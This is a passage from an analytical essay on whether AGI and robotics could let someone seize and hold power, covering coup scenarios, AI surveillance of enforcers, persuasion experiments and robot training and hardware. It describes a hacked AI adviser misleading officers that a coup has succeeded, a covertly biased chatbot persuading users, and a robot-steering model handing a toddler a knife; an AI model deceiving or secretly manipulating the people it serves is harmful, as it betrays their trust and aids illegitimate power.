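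The routes through hacking, obedience and secret loyalty all require the army to have robots, and a secret build-up requires factories that run without people. But the army would not have to be fully automated. Davidson suggests in his AXRP interview that controlling 10% of the forces might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A coup by robots could therefore come some time before robots could police a whole country.

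Forethought also describes two routes that need no automated forces. One is an executive coup, in which a head of state removes the checks on his power, usually one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century that many observers considered authoritarian by 2020. In Forethought's scenario, the head of state puts all leading AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to help his party win landslide elections with carefully targeted messages. He also uses them to watch the public and find grounds for prosecuting his opponents, which governments often have the legal power to do but lack the staff for. He then has the AI systems attack the country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody is strong enough to stop him.

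The other route is a military coup in which AI gives advice. In this scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few senior officers decide that the civilian government is endangering the country, and they hack the adviser. They use it to tell everyone in the armed forces at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plotters occupy the main government buildings, and no one in the military resists. Singh says plotters have long captured radio stations for the same purpose, because soldiers join the side they expect to win. The plan would be much harder to carry out if officers used advisers from several suppliers or telephoned one another.

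Both scenarios are conjecture, and Davidson has doubts about how much AI advice could help a plotter. When the interviewer asked whether a head of state could succeed with exclusive access to powerful AI but no loyal AI forces, he called it "a lot less clear". He thinks the obvious use of such advice would be to get loyal AI systems into the army and the government. He also expects AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding, because a program can quickly check whether code works but not whether a political plan does. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), an analysis of how civilian control could fail, treats a sudden coup as probably less plausible than a slow consolidation of power, in which officials would still sign decisions but automated systems would determine which decisions they could make.

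### How AI could watch and direct enforcers

Someone who took power by either route would still depend on people with guns. AI might make them less likely to desert by monitoring them closely, finding the disloyal early and telling each of them what to do.

The best evidence that software can direct enforcers comes from Xinjiang, China. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a security company reverse-engineered an app that police and other officials used there. The app connected them to a central system that collected data from checkpoints, phones, petrol stations and electricity meters. When the system found something unusual, it sent an officer an "investigative mission". If someone had used a lot of electricity, for example, the app showed the officer the dates and the meter reading. The officer had to find out why, pick an explanation such as "renovation"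 from a menu and decide whether the police should investigate further. For people the system flagged at checkpoints, the code listed three possible responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation or make an immediate arrest.

The app also scored the officials on how well they completed their tasks, and their superiors could use it to assign work and follow its progress. Software was directing and grading enforcers years before AGI, during a campaign in which the government held up to a million people in camps. It is not known whether the app also made them more loyal. Human Rights Watch could study the app's code but could not log in, so it could not measure how the scores affected the officials' behaviour. The government was also in no danger of falling, so their loyalty was never seriously tested.

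Dictators have long used people to look for disloyalty in their armies. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* (Matthews, 2022) studies political officers, loyalists whom a regime places inside military units. Matthews says they watch for suspicious behaviour and report it, often through the ruling party, so that the regime can act before the plotters do. The usual alternative is to set up rival forces that can fight each other, which are better at resisting a coup but worse at noticing a plot. A political officer can listen to only a few conversations, whereas AI could read every message that soldiers send. In principle, a ruler could use AI to monitor every unit and keep his rival forces too.

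Nobody has shown that AI can predict a mutiny, and there are reasons to doubt that it can. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, stress that police would struggle to find organisers in a large city, because even accurate software mostly flags innocent people when real opponents are rare.

This problem is less serious for a ruler who is checking his own police. Suppose that 300 of the 300,000 officers in the earlier example are plotting against him, and that the software classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of loyal officers correctly. It flags 297 plotters and about 3,000 loyal officers. Only one in eleven of those flagged is a plotter, but the ruler does not need to know which, because he can move them all to desk jobs and lose about 1% of his force.

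Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that better AI will not solve the problem, because people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors. A colonel, for example, has good reason to hide discontent in his regiment. AI could bypass him by reading the soldiers' messages, but the soldiers would soon learn to be careful about what they write.

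A harder problem is that a mutiny may have no plotters to find until it is about to begin. The soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next morning. Software that rated them on their conduct the first day would have classed them as obedient. If Singh is right, many soldiers don't decide what to do until they see what the others are doing.

Surveillance might therefore protect a ruler more by keeping soldiers from talking to one another than by identifying the disloyal. A soldier who believes that the system records every word is unlikely to ask his comrades whether they would shoot. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a similar effect on citizens, who censor themselves because they think the state sees more than it does. They call this a bluff and expect it to stop working once people see the system fail.

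The idea that AI could direct enforcers step by step is even more speculative. AI could guide an untrained person through a search or an arrest by earpiece, much as it might direct factory workers. A ruler could then choose police for loyalty and worry less about their skill. He would also need fewer planners, analysts and dispatchers, who know enough to leak a plan before anyone carries it out. But enforcers could still refuse to shoot, and the Xinjiang app provides no evidence on whether people obey cruel orders more readily when the orders are split into small tasks.

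### How persuasive AI is

The evidence on persuasion is much better, because researchers can test persuasion on volunteers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved participants' ratings than a non-political chat did.

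| Persuader | Change in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their average reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. AI did no better than the coached debaters when it was limited to human length and speed. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

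In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by about 21 pence. The effects mostly faded. Among participants who rated the policies again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

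All these participants had agreed to take part in the conversation, but a government or company that wanted to influence the public secretly would have to work its message into conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters, who first used a specially built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

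The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by about one point, which was within the margin of error. A broader measure that combined three questions did show a small effect. Covert persuasion had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it, 40% of the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. Participants whose usual conversations gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments but did not change their minds more. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

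A one-point effect from a secretly biased chatbot could decide a close election but could not produce a landslide. The head of state in Forethought's scenario relies instead on targeted messages and influence campaigns. The experiment did not test these, but Velez and colleagues note that existing research suggests targeting also has modest effects. They acknowledge that a determined company's chatbot might have a larger effect, since they told theirs to be restrained and did not train it to persuade.

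They also note that a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument. An army, however, could order every soldier to spend an hour a week with a persuasive AI, and repetition might make up for the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found. No one has tested this, and we can infer little from the experiments about how soldiers would respond to an argument for breaking the law. But a coup may not require changing anyone's opinion. The hacked adviser in Forethought's scenario only has to mislead officers for a few hours about what their colleagues are doing, not change their views on policy.

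### Whether a government could stop needing its citizens

Binder argues that an automated state would have less reason to answer to its people. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and this dependence has helped make them accountable. Full automation, he writes, "could make every state a petrostate". Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and often do.

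Binder describes a world in which machines do all physical production, so his argument applies in full only once robots exist. The part about taxpayers might apply earlier. If AI did most office work, a government could raise much of its revenue from a few AI companies, and Forethought expects this to weaken the government's economic reason to keep citizens prosperous. Millions of office workers would lose the influence they have as workers and taxpayers.

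The part about soldiers would not apply before robots. Oil states still need people to guard the palace and the pipelines. Some workers might gain influence in the meantime. If AI made cognitive work cheap, physical work would be among the scarcest things in the economy, as in the weak-link model. A government that lived on revenue from data centres would depend on the people who maintain the power lines and cooling systems. A few thousand of them on strike could do more harm to its finances than a tax revolt by a million clerks. Until robots could replace these technicians, a ruler would have to keep them content, as he would his police. He could do that by paying them generously, since they would be a small part of the population.

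### Seizing power and keeping it

The main objection to the idea that robots are unnecessary is that power is easier to take than to keep. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor of Germany, while the elected government fled. The trade unions and the governing Social Democrats called a general strike, which cut off Berlin's trams, gas and electricity. Civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused him money. He gave up after four days.

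AGI could have drafted Kapp's decrees, run the ministries and perhaps made payments without the bank's officials, but it could not have shovelled coal into the power stations. People still have to repair cables and pumps today. Forethought expects strikes to lose their force once AI can replace the workers, but replacing physical workers requires robots. Mass refusal would therefore be weaker after AGI than it was in 1920, though it could still bring down a government.

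Public refusal can fail even against a government without robots. In January 2026, millions of Iranians protested in all 31 provinces. The state had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but Anastasopoulos and Lian note that these could not keep people off the streets. The regime survived because enough of its forces, with help from foreign militias, were willing to fire on the crowds. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

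Even a successful uprising may leave much of the old system in place. The political scientists Koehler and Albrecht studied military coups that followed mass uprisings in undemocratic countries and found that the army's leaders usually stepped in to preserve the regime's authoritarian structure, regardless of who lost office.

*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a thesis that includes data on power grabs by sitting leaders from 1945 to 2024, finds that leaders brought to power by coups last a significantly shorter time than leaders who extend their own power while in office. This is perhaps because a sitting leader's soldiers and officials are already used to obeying him. It may also be that only strong leaders try to extend their power, in which case the method itself explains less of the difference. Either way, the finding suggests that the executive coup is the more dangerous of Forethought's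 two routes without robots.

Someone who seized power soon after AGI would have to keep the support of human enforcers only until robots could replace them, so his government would have to survive for the length of the lag. The table shows its chance of lasting that long if its risk of falling were the same every year. The risks are invented for illustration.

| Yearly risk of losing power | Lag of 3 years | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 30 years |
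|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 15% | 61% | 20% | 1% |

Even a shaky government would probably survive a three-year lag before it had robot police, but over a thirty-year lag it would almost certainly fall, and a fairly secure government probably would too. The date of robotic coercion therefore matters even if nobody needs robots to seize power. Monitoring and persuasion could make a long lag easier to survive by reducing the risk of falling in any given year, but there is still little evidence that they would keep enforcers loyal.

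Future uprisings could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare how many units desert or refuse orders under governments that use AI to monitor their soldiers and under similar governments that do not. Armies could test the hacked adviser in an exercise by giving officers a false report that their colleagues had changed sides and counting how many checked it before acting. The strongest evidence that power can be seized without robots would be a ruler who lost the support of most of his officials and soldiers but governed for years afterwards, with AI doing the officials' work and a small number of armed people enforcing his orders. If such rulers instead fell as soon as their police stopped obeying, human enforcers would still be the main check on power, and would remain so until robots could replace them.

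## Whether simulation can teach robots quickly enough

Of the five parts of the lag, AI seems best placed to shorten the development of control software, because a robot can do much of its practice inside a computer. In sim-to-real transfer, engineers train a control program in simulation and then run it on a real robot. They already use this method to make robots walk, climb stairs and do backflips. If it could also teach a robot to arrest someone, AGI might finish the software within months, but if robots have to learn by grappling with real people, the software will take as long as that practice takes.

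### How a robot practises in simulation

A robot's control program, which roboticists call a policy, reads the sensors many times a second and sets what each motor does next. In most recent systems the policy is a neural network, and its output is close to random before training.

Engineers start with a physics simulator, software that calculates how a body moves under gravity, motor forces and contact. They then write a reward, a formula that scores the robot's behavior at each moment. A reward for walking might give points for moving at the requested speed and deduct them for falling over or jerking the joints. The computer runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. After a few seconds of simulated movement, a learning algorithm adjusts the neural network that controls the copies to make high-scoring actions more likely, and the copies try again.

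A robot that practises in only one simulator learns its quirks. If the floor is always equally slippery, for example, the robot may settle on a gait that works on no other floor. Engineers therefore vary the physics from copy to copy, so that one robot has a heavy torso, another has weak motors and another gets its sensor readings late. Training looks for the network weights *θ* that give the highest average score over all these variations:

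*J*(*θ*) = average over *ξ* of (*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …)

Here *ξ* is one random draw of masses, friction, delays and so on, *r*₁ is the reward at the first step, and *γ* is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count a little less. Suppose that floors are dry, damp or icy with equal probability, and that the reward is one for arriving and zero for falling. A fast gait arrives 100%, 90% and 20% of the time, and a careful gait arrives 85% of the time on every floor:

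fast gait: (100% + 90% + 20%) ÷ 3 = 70%

careful gait: (85% + 85% + 85%) ÷ 3 = 85%

Training a robot on a range of simulated floors favours a careful gait. Engineers hope that the real floor will resemble one of the simulated ones. This training does not guarantee that the gait will work on a floor outside that range, and a very wide range tends to produce robots that move slowly and too cautiously.

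Next, the engineers copy the network to a real robot, where it sometimes works without further training. *Simulation and Human Mocap* reports that this happened with HOVER, a controller for humanoids that Nvidia and its collaborators trained in simulation. An operator can steer HOVER with a joystick, a headset or an exoskeleton. When a network fails on the real robot, engineers record how the robot moves, correct the simulator to match and train the network again, or they let it continue learning on the real robot.

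The attraction is speed. If a computer runs 4,096 copies at ten times real speed, then

practice per day = 4,096 × 10 ÷ 365 ≈ 112 years

Both numbers are illustrative but realistic for walking. A simulator that also has to generate camera images and model how cloth bends is much slower. If each copy ran at a tenth of real speed, the same 4,096 copies would together get only about one year of practice a day.

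### Where transfer breaks down

Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but is notoriously unreliable for robots that handle objects. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, explains why in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). A hand touches an object at many points that keep changing, both surfaces deform slightly, and friction depends on roughness too fine to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

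Programs for even very simple handling tasks can succeed in simulation and fail on a real robot. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked three AI coding agents to write programs that push a T-shaped block into a marked outline. All three succeeded in simulation, but two failed on a real robot because friction and the block's movement varied from one trial to the next.

Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones because a sleeve, for example, can crumple in countless ways. Robots also wear out as gears loosen and rubber fingertips go smooth, so one that matched its simulator in January may not match it in June. Engineers can simulate this wear too, but they first have to measure it on worn machines.

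People are the hardest of all to simulate, because they react. A man whom a robot takes by the arm may go limp, cling to a railing or grab the robot's camera. Engineers could train a simulated person to escape while the robot trains to hold on, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. If *ψ* stands for the weights of the simulated person, training would look for

the highest over *θ* of the lowest over *ψ* of *J*(*θ*, *ψ*)

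Training in simulation works for chess because the simulated rules are the real rules. In a simulated struggle, the person can discover only the escapes that the simulator allows. If the simulator fixes clothes to the body, the robot never learns to handle a man who slips out of his jacket. The reward is also hard to write. To teach a robot not to break a wrist, engineers need to know how much force a wrist can take, which varies from person to person. A ruler who did not care about injuries could leave that part out of the reward.

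### Walking is well ahead of handling

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported a test in which leading language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs per task, could keep its notes and code, and was then tested in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation run. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs across ten tasks, with perfect scores for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

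Language models are too slow to balance a robot by themselves. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that driving a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models tested produced fewer than one every two seconds. Even when the simulator paused to wait for their commands, none could get a collapsed humanoid to its feet. The models did far better when a ready-made policy handled the movement and they only gave directions. For now, a robot guard would need a fast policy to move its limbs and could use a language model to direct it.

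The best results in handling objects with real robots come from systems that learn from real data. Google DeepMind announced its latest such system on 10 November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In tests on more than 200 tasks, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's, depending on the kind of task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports large gains on some tasks, such as closing the lid of a toolbox, where the success rate rose from 0% to 93%.

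The company also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. There, a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from bins and sorted them into the order the line needed, with 96% success. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number or length of the trials.

| Task | Robot | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
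| Walking to a goal | Simulated humanoid, all models | 100% | Artificial Analysis |
| Putting a dish in a dishwasher | Simulated humanoid, all models | 6% | Artificial Analysis |
| Putting laundry in a washing machine | Simulated humanoid, all models | 0% | Artificial Analysis |
| Closing a toolbox | Real robot, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% | 智东西 |
| Taking down a hanging cup | Real robot, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% | 智东西 |
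| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | Real robot, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% | 智东西 |
| Sorting car parts | Real humanoid, Gemini models | 96% | 凤凰网 |

A 96% success rate is less impressive in a job with many steps. If an arrest took ten steps and the robot managed each one 96% of the time, it would complete only about 66% of arrests. Unlike a bracket, a person may also resist, which could lower the success rate at each step.

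Still, progress has become very fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index. The leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed 2024 rival doubled about every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks. On one set of real-robot tests, the best language model now completes a tenth of the hardest tasks, taking about 30 minutes and $115 for each success. Playground calculates that a year at the recent pace would raise that share to nine-tenths, at about three minutes and $12 per success, while a year at the older pace would raise it to only a quarter. The faster forecast could easily be wrong, because it extends three months of data and most of the rise came from two models released within eight days of each other. Three minutes per task would also be far too slow for a physical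 struggle with a person.

The lag depends heavily on whether such gains come with general intelligence alone. Across 21 language models, Playground finds that those better at coding are usually better at controlling robots (rank correlation 0.81), so AGI might bring much of the control software with it. But the two newest leading models control robots much better than their coding scores predict, and Playground suggests that their developers trained them specifically for robots. If so, some of the skill depends on robot data, which AGI would still have to collect.

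General models also have weaknesses that would matter if they controlled robots on a street. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, four of them beat dedicated robot policies at following instructions and judging space, but trailed a dedicated policy at opening doors and pouring. Noisy or partly blocked camera images hurt all four, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese report on the contest. Smoke or paint would have a similar effect. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found that Claude models that behaved well in written scenarios often misread the same scenes when steering a simulated robot. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but a robot that makes such mistakes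 may also seize the wrong person in a crowd.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's best-known argument for patience is that robots have far less training data than large language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large language model. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of practice, which people had collected by teleoperation, steering robots through each task repeatedly.

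Simulation could easily supply the missing amount of practice. One computer simulating 112 years of practice a day would produce 100,000 years' worth in about two and a half years, and a hundred computers would take nine days. But much of the simulated practice at handling objects would be subtly wrong. Online video is another possible source, and YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it. Goldberg thinks, though, that recovering exact finger movements from flat images will stay unsolved for the foreseeable future.

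His own answer is to put robots to work and save what they record. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, with people stepping in when a package fell. At that rate the gap would effectively never close, but more robots would collect data faster. If each robot works 20 hours a day, 1,000 robots would need about 120 years to record 100,000 years of practice, 100,000 robots would need 14 months, and a million would need about six weeks. An industrial explosion would therefore solve the data problem for factory work soon after it began. It would do less for policing, because a robot that stacks boxes all day learns nothing about people who fight back. A ruler would need to arrange practice against resisting people separately, with volunteers, soldiers or prisoners.

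Robots may also need much less data than Goldberg's comparison implies. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that the company Physical Intelligence can teach a robot a new task from a few hundred demonstrations because it starts with a model that has already learned from text and images what a teapot is. Holson warns that the robot may fail if the table, lighting or sock changes. Each step towards coping with such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. So the gap is probably smaller than 100,000 years for any one skill, but still large for a robot that has to work in every home in a city.

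### Rodney Brooks on touch

Lee and Brooks both doubt that robot hands are good enough. Brooks also doubts that robots have the right data to learn from. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that machines learned to recognise speech and images only because engineers already had good ways to record and encode sound and light. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, so companies that train humanoids on videos of human hands are leaving out most of what hands sense.

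A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long. He calls it "pure fantasy" to expect humanoids to match human handiwork within decades.

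The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had learned to light matches while she could still feel her fingers. As one reader replied, a machine that never had touch might learn to use other signals. Brooks answered that he doesn't object to other sensors, only to the claim that ordinary cameras will be enough. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody who lacks touch can reach into a bag's inner pocket and pull out the right object without looking.

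Later results have weakened the claim about cameras. Holson, who works with Brooks, published 15 household challenges in September 2025, and Brooks cited them as examples of what robots could not do. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them without force sensors, including using a key and spreading peanut butter on bread. A camera near the robot's fingers shows how far the rubber fingertips and the knife bend, which lets the model infer the force. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

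Brooks's point about pockets is still valid, and it applies to police work. An officer searching a suspect feels for a knife under a coat, where a wrist camera can't see. A government could use scanners for some searches, but holding a struggling person also depends on touch, because the robot's own arm often blocks its view of what it is gripping.

### World models as a replacement for simulators

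A learned world model could avoid some of the trouble with hand-built physics, because nobody has to write equations for things like a crumpling sleeve. The model is a neural network that learns from video to predict what a camera will see after a given action, and a robot can practise inside those predictions. The New World reported that Google's Genie 3 generates environments that a robot could explore in this way to produce training data.

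World models are appealing for coercion because they could learn how people twist, pull and run, which no engineer can write down. The internet is full of videos of wrestling, brawls and arrests for them to learn from. But video does not record how hard anyone is pulling, so a robot might learn where to put its hands but not how tightly to grip. Small prediction errors also build up. If each predicted step were right 99% of the time, a sequence of 100 steps would be right throughout only 37% of the time. A policy trained inside such a model also tends to exploit the model's mistakes.

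Some developers instead fine-tune a video model to control the robot directly. These systems usually still need new teleoperated recordings for each new robot or task, according to *清华姚班、哈佛学霸，让机器人自己写代码、练技能，终于不用人手把手带了* (2026), another 智东西 report. World models may therefore reduce the need for real practice but not remove it.

### AI that runs the experiments

Much of robot learning is trial and error by engineers, who rewrite the reward, adjust the simulator and start again. AI began to take over this work in 2023 with Eureka, a system from Nvidia and several universities that used the language model GPT-4 to write rewards as computer code. Eureka trained simulated robots on these rewards, then gave the results to GPT-4 to improve the code. On 83% of its tasks, the rewards outperformed those written by human experts. A successor, DrEureka, also chose how widely to vary the simulated physics,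 and its training enabled a real four-legged robot to walk on a yoga ball.

By mid-2026, AI models could handle the whole training process for simple walking. Berman and colleagues gave several models a graphics processor and four hours, and let them design the reward, the training environment and the network. The strongest models consistently trained competent policies for a four-legged robot. But in runs where the robot could start on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

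Agents now experiment on real robots as well. In ENPIRE, people first help an agent to build safety limits, a way to put the objects back and a program that checks whether the robot succeeded for each task. The agent then works alone, reading papers, changing the training code, running the robot and studying the failures. Xiao and colleagues report 99% success at tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie, but they count a run as successful if the robot manages the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on a little over 40% of them would reach the same figure. A robot trying to detain a suspect may not get eight tries, because the suspect could run away after the first.

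Other systems work in similar ways. RAX, from Harvard, Nvidia and other institutions, gives a coding agent a robot, an instruction and at most a few goal images or visual demonstrations, and lets it explore without a person steering the robot. In an air-fryer task, the agent spent 44 minutes and wrote 23 analysis scripts before its first successful grasp. It then saved what worked as a program the robot could repeat quickly. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes a system that averaged 91.1% on eight real handling tasks after agents refined their code through physical trials.

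How much AGI could speed up robot learning depends on which steps take the most time. Xiao and colleagues cut the time to learn the block-pushing task from about five hours to two by using eight robots and eight agents instead of one of each, so eight times the equipment made learning 2.5 times as fast. The robots often stood idle while agents read logs or wrote code, and did so more as the team grew. Faster AI would remove that waiting, but not the time spent on trials.

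Improvements in robot learning also don't automatically lead to further improvements, as they do in automated AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a policy that gets better at grasping still cannot edit its own training program, so a coding agent has to do it.

Agents can also build the simulators themselves. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses work in which agents set up simulated tasks and write their rewards without any demonstrations. O'Shei warns that the robot then learns whatever the agent's simulator assumes about friction and sensor noise, and someone still has to check the result on hardware. AGI could design better measurements and correct the simulator sooner, which would probably greatly reduce the number of physical trials. Robots can run those trials day and night when they are handling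 pins and boxes, but each trial of restraint needs a person.

### A test for restraint

Trials with people are also dangerous. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-size walking humanoid, because it balances by pumping energy into its legs and can hit someone very hard when it falls. A robot scaled up to twice its height has eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy. Small humanoids are safer to practise with, but success with one would not show that a machine strong enough to hold a grown man could hold him safely.

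A trial with strangers could provide convincing evidence that robots can learn to restrain people mainly in simulation. A developer would train a policy against simulated people only, freeze it and put it on a full-size robot. The robot would then face 300 volunteers of different builds in ordinary clothes, who could use any tactic and would be paid extra for getting away. It would have one attempt at each person, with a few minutes to grab, handcuff and move the volunteer through a door into a cell. Success with 95% of them would be remarkable. If nobody suffered a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury would probably be below 1%. Even a rate slightly below 1% would be high for a police force that makes thousands of arrests a day, but a ruler indifferent to injuries would need only the high success rate.

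The developer should then give an identical robot several months of practice with other volunteers and repeat the trial. If the second robot did hardly any better, the first would have learned nearly everything that mattered in simulation, and AGI could plausibly cut this part of the lag to months. If the first robot caught 40% and the second 95%, the second would have learned most of its skill from real struggles, and the pace would depend on how many robots and people a government could bring together for practice.

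## Whether AI can speed up research on actuators, batteries and materials

Better control software cannot strengthen a robot's grip or stop its joints from wearing out. How much AGI could shorten the hardware part of the lag depends on how far today's robot bodies fall short and how much of the time needed to improve them is spent waiting for physical tests.

### What limits a robot's body

An actuator is the assembly that moves a joint, usually an electric motor with a reducer and control electronics. A motor small enough to fit in an elbow spins fast but produces little torque, so the reducer lowers the speed and raises the torque. With a ratio of 50 to 1, a motor that produces 1 newton-metre can deliver nearly 50 at the joint, enough to hold about 10 kg at the end of a half-metre arm if the arm weighed nothing. But gearing also multiplies the motor's effective inertia at the joint by the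 square of the ratio, in this case 2,500. When someone yanks the arm, the motor cannot speed up quickly enough to give way, and the gear teeth take the shock. A larger motor needs less gearing, but it adds weight that other joints have to carry.

Heat limits how long a joint can keep pulling. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) distinguishes peak torque, which a joint can produce for less than half a second, from continuous torque, which it can sustain without overheating. A robot with high peak torque might therefore grab a suspect but soon have to loosen its grip. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026), in which a humanoid learns to swing by its arms, includes a heat model based on real motor failures. In that model, a joint eventually reaches its temperature limit under any constant load above a fifth of its stall torque, the torque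 at which the motor can no longer turn. For a stall torque of 40 newton-metres, that threshold is 8 newton-metres, which would support less than 3 kg held 30 cm from the joint.

Better design can raise this limit. *RAIPAL* (2026) describes a new humanoid arm and works out how much heat each joint can shed:

allowed heat = (maximum temperature − air temperature) ÷ thermal resistance

The arm's maximum temperature is 80 °C, and the tests took place at 20 °C. On a 40 °C day, each joint could shed a third less heat. Because heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of torque, the torque each joint could sustain would fall by about 18%. At 20 °C, the torque the arm could sustain without overheating largely exceeded human endurance at every joint. This is good evidence that electric arms can match human stamina, but not that electric hands can or that the gears will last.

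Friction wastes energy and wears gears out. *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model* (Deniz, Vega and Parsons, 2026) found that friction accounted for most of the power use at five of the seven joints in the Unitree G1's arm, including all three in the wrist. Stronger magnets would do little to reduce friction in those joints, which need better gears and lubricants. A joint that moves once a second for 20 hours a day makes 26 million movements a year. Many humanoids use strain-wave reducers, which bend a thin steel ring with every turn until the metal fatigues.

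Hands are the hardest part to build, because a dozen or more motors have to fit into very little space. Designers can put tiny, weak motors in the hand, or put larger ones in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, which stretch and fray. The fingers also need touch sensors that survive knocks.

Boston Dynamics (2026) gives these figures for Atlas, one of the most capable humanoids on sale:

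| Property | Atlas |
|---|---|
| Height and weight | 1.9 m, 90 kg |
| Load, for a moment | 50 kg |
| Load, sustained | 30 kg |
| Load in one hand | 20 kg |
| Running time | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting |
| Battery | Robot swaps it in 3 minutes; recharges in 1.5 hours |
| Operating temperature | −20 to 40 °C |

Three Atlas robots could in principle carry a 75 kg protester who had gone limp. Police often send several officers to do the same job, so Atlas's limited strength does not by itself rule it out. The figures do not show whether its hands could keep hold of someone who twists and kicks.

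Running time is easier to work out:

running time = battery energy ÷ average power

*F.03 Battery Development*, by the American robot maker Figure, reports that the Figure 03 humanoid has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery and runs for five hours, which implies an average power draw of 460 watts. Heavy lifting halves Atlas's running time, so it must roughly double the power draw. If it did the same to Figure 03, the battery would last 2,300 ÷ 920 = 2.5 hours. Standing still takes much less power. In *X2-N* (2026), a smaller wheel-legged humanoid drew 74 watts while standing, although its joints produced less than one watt of mechanical power.

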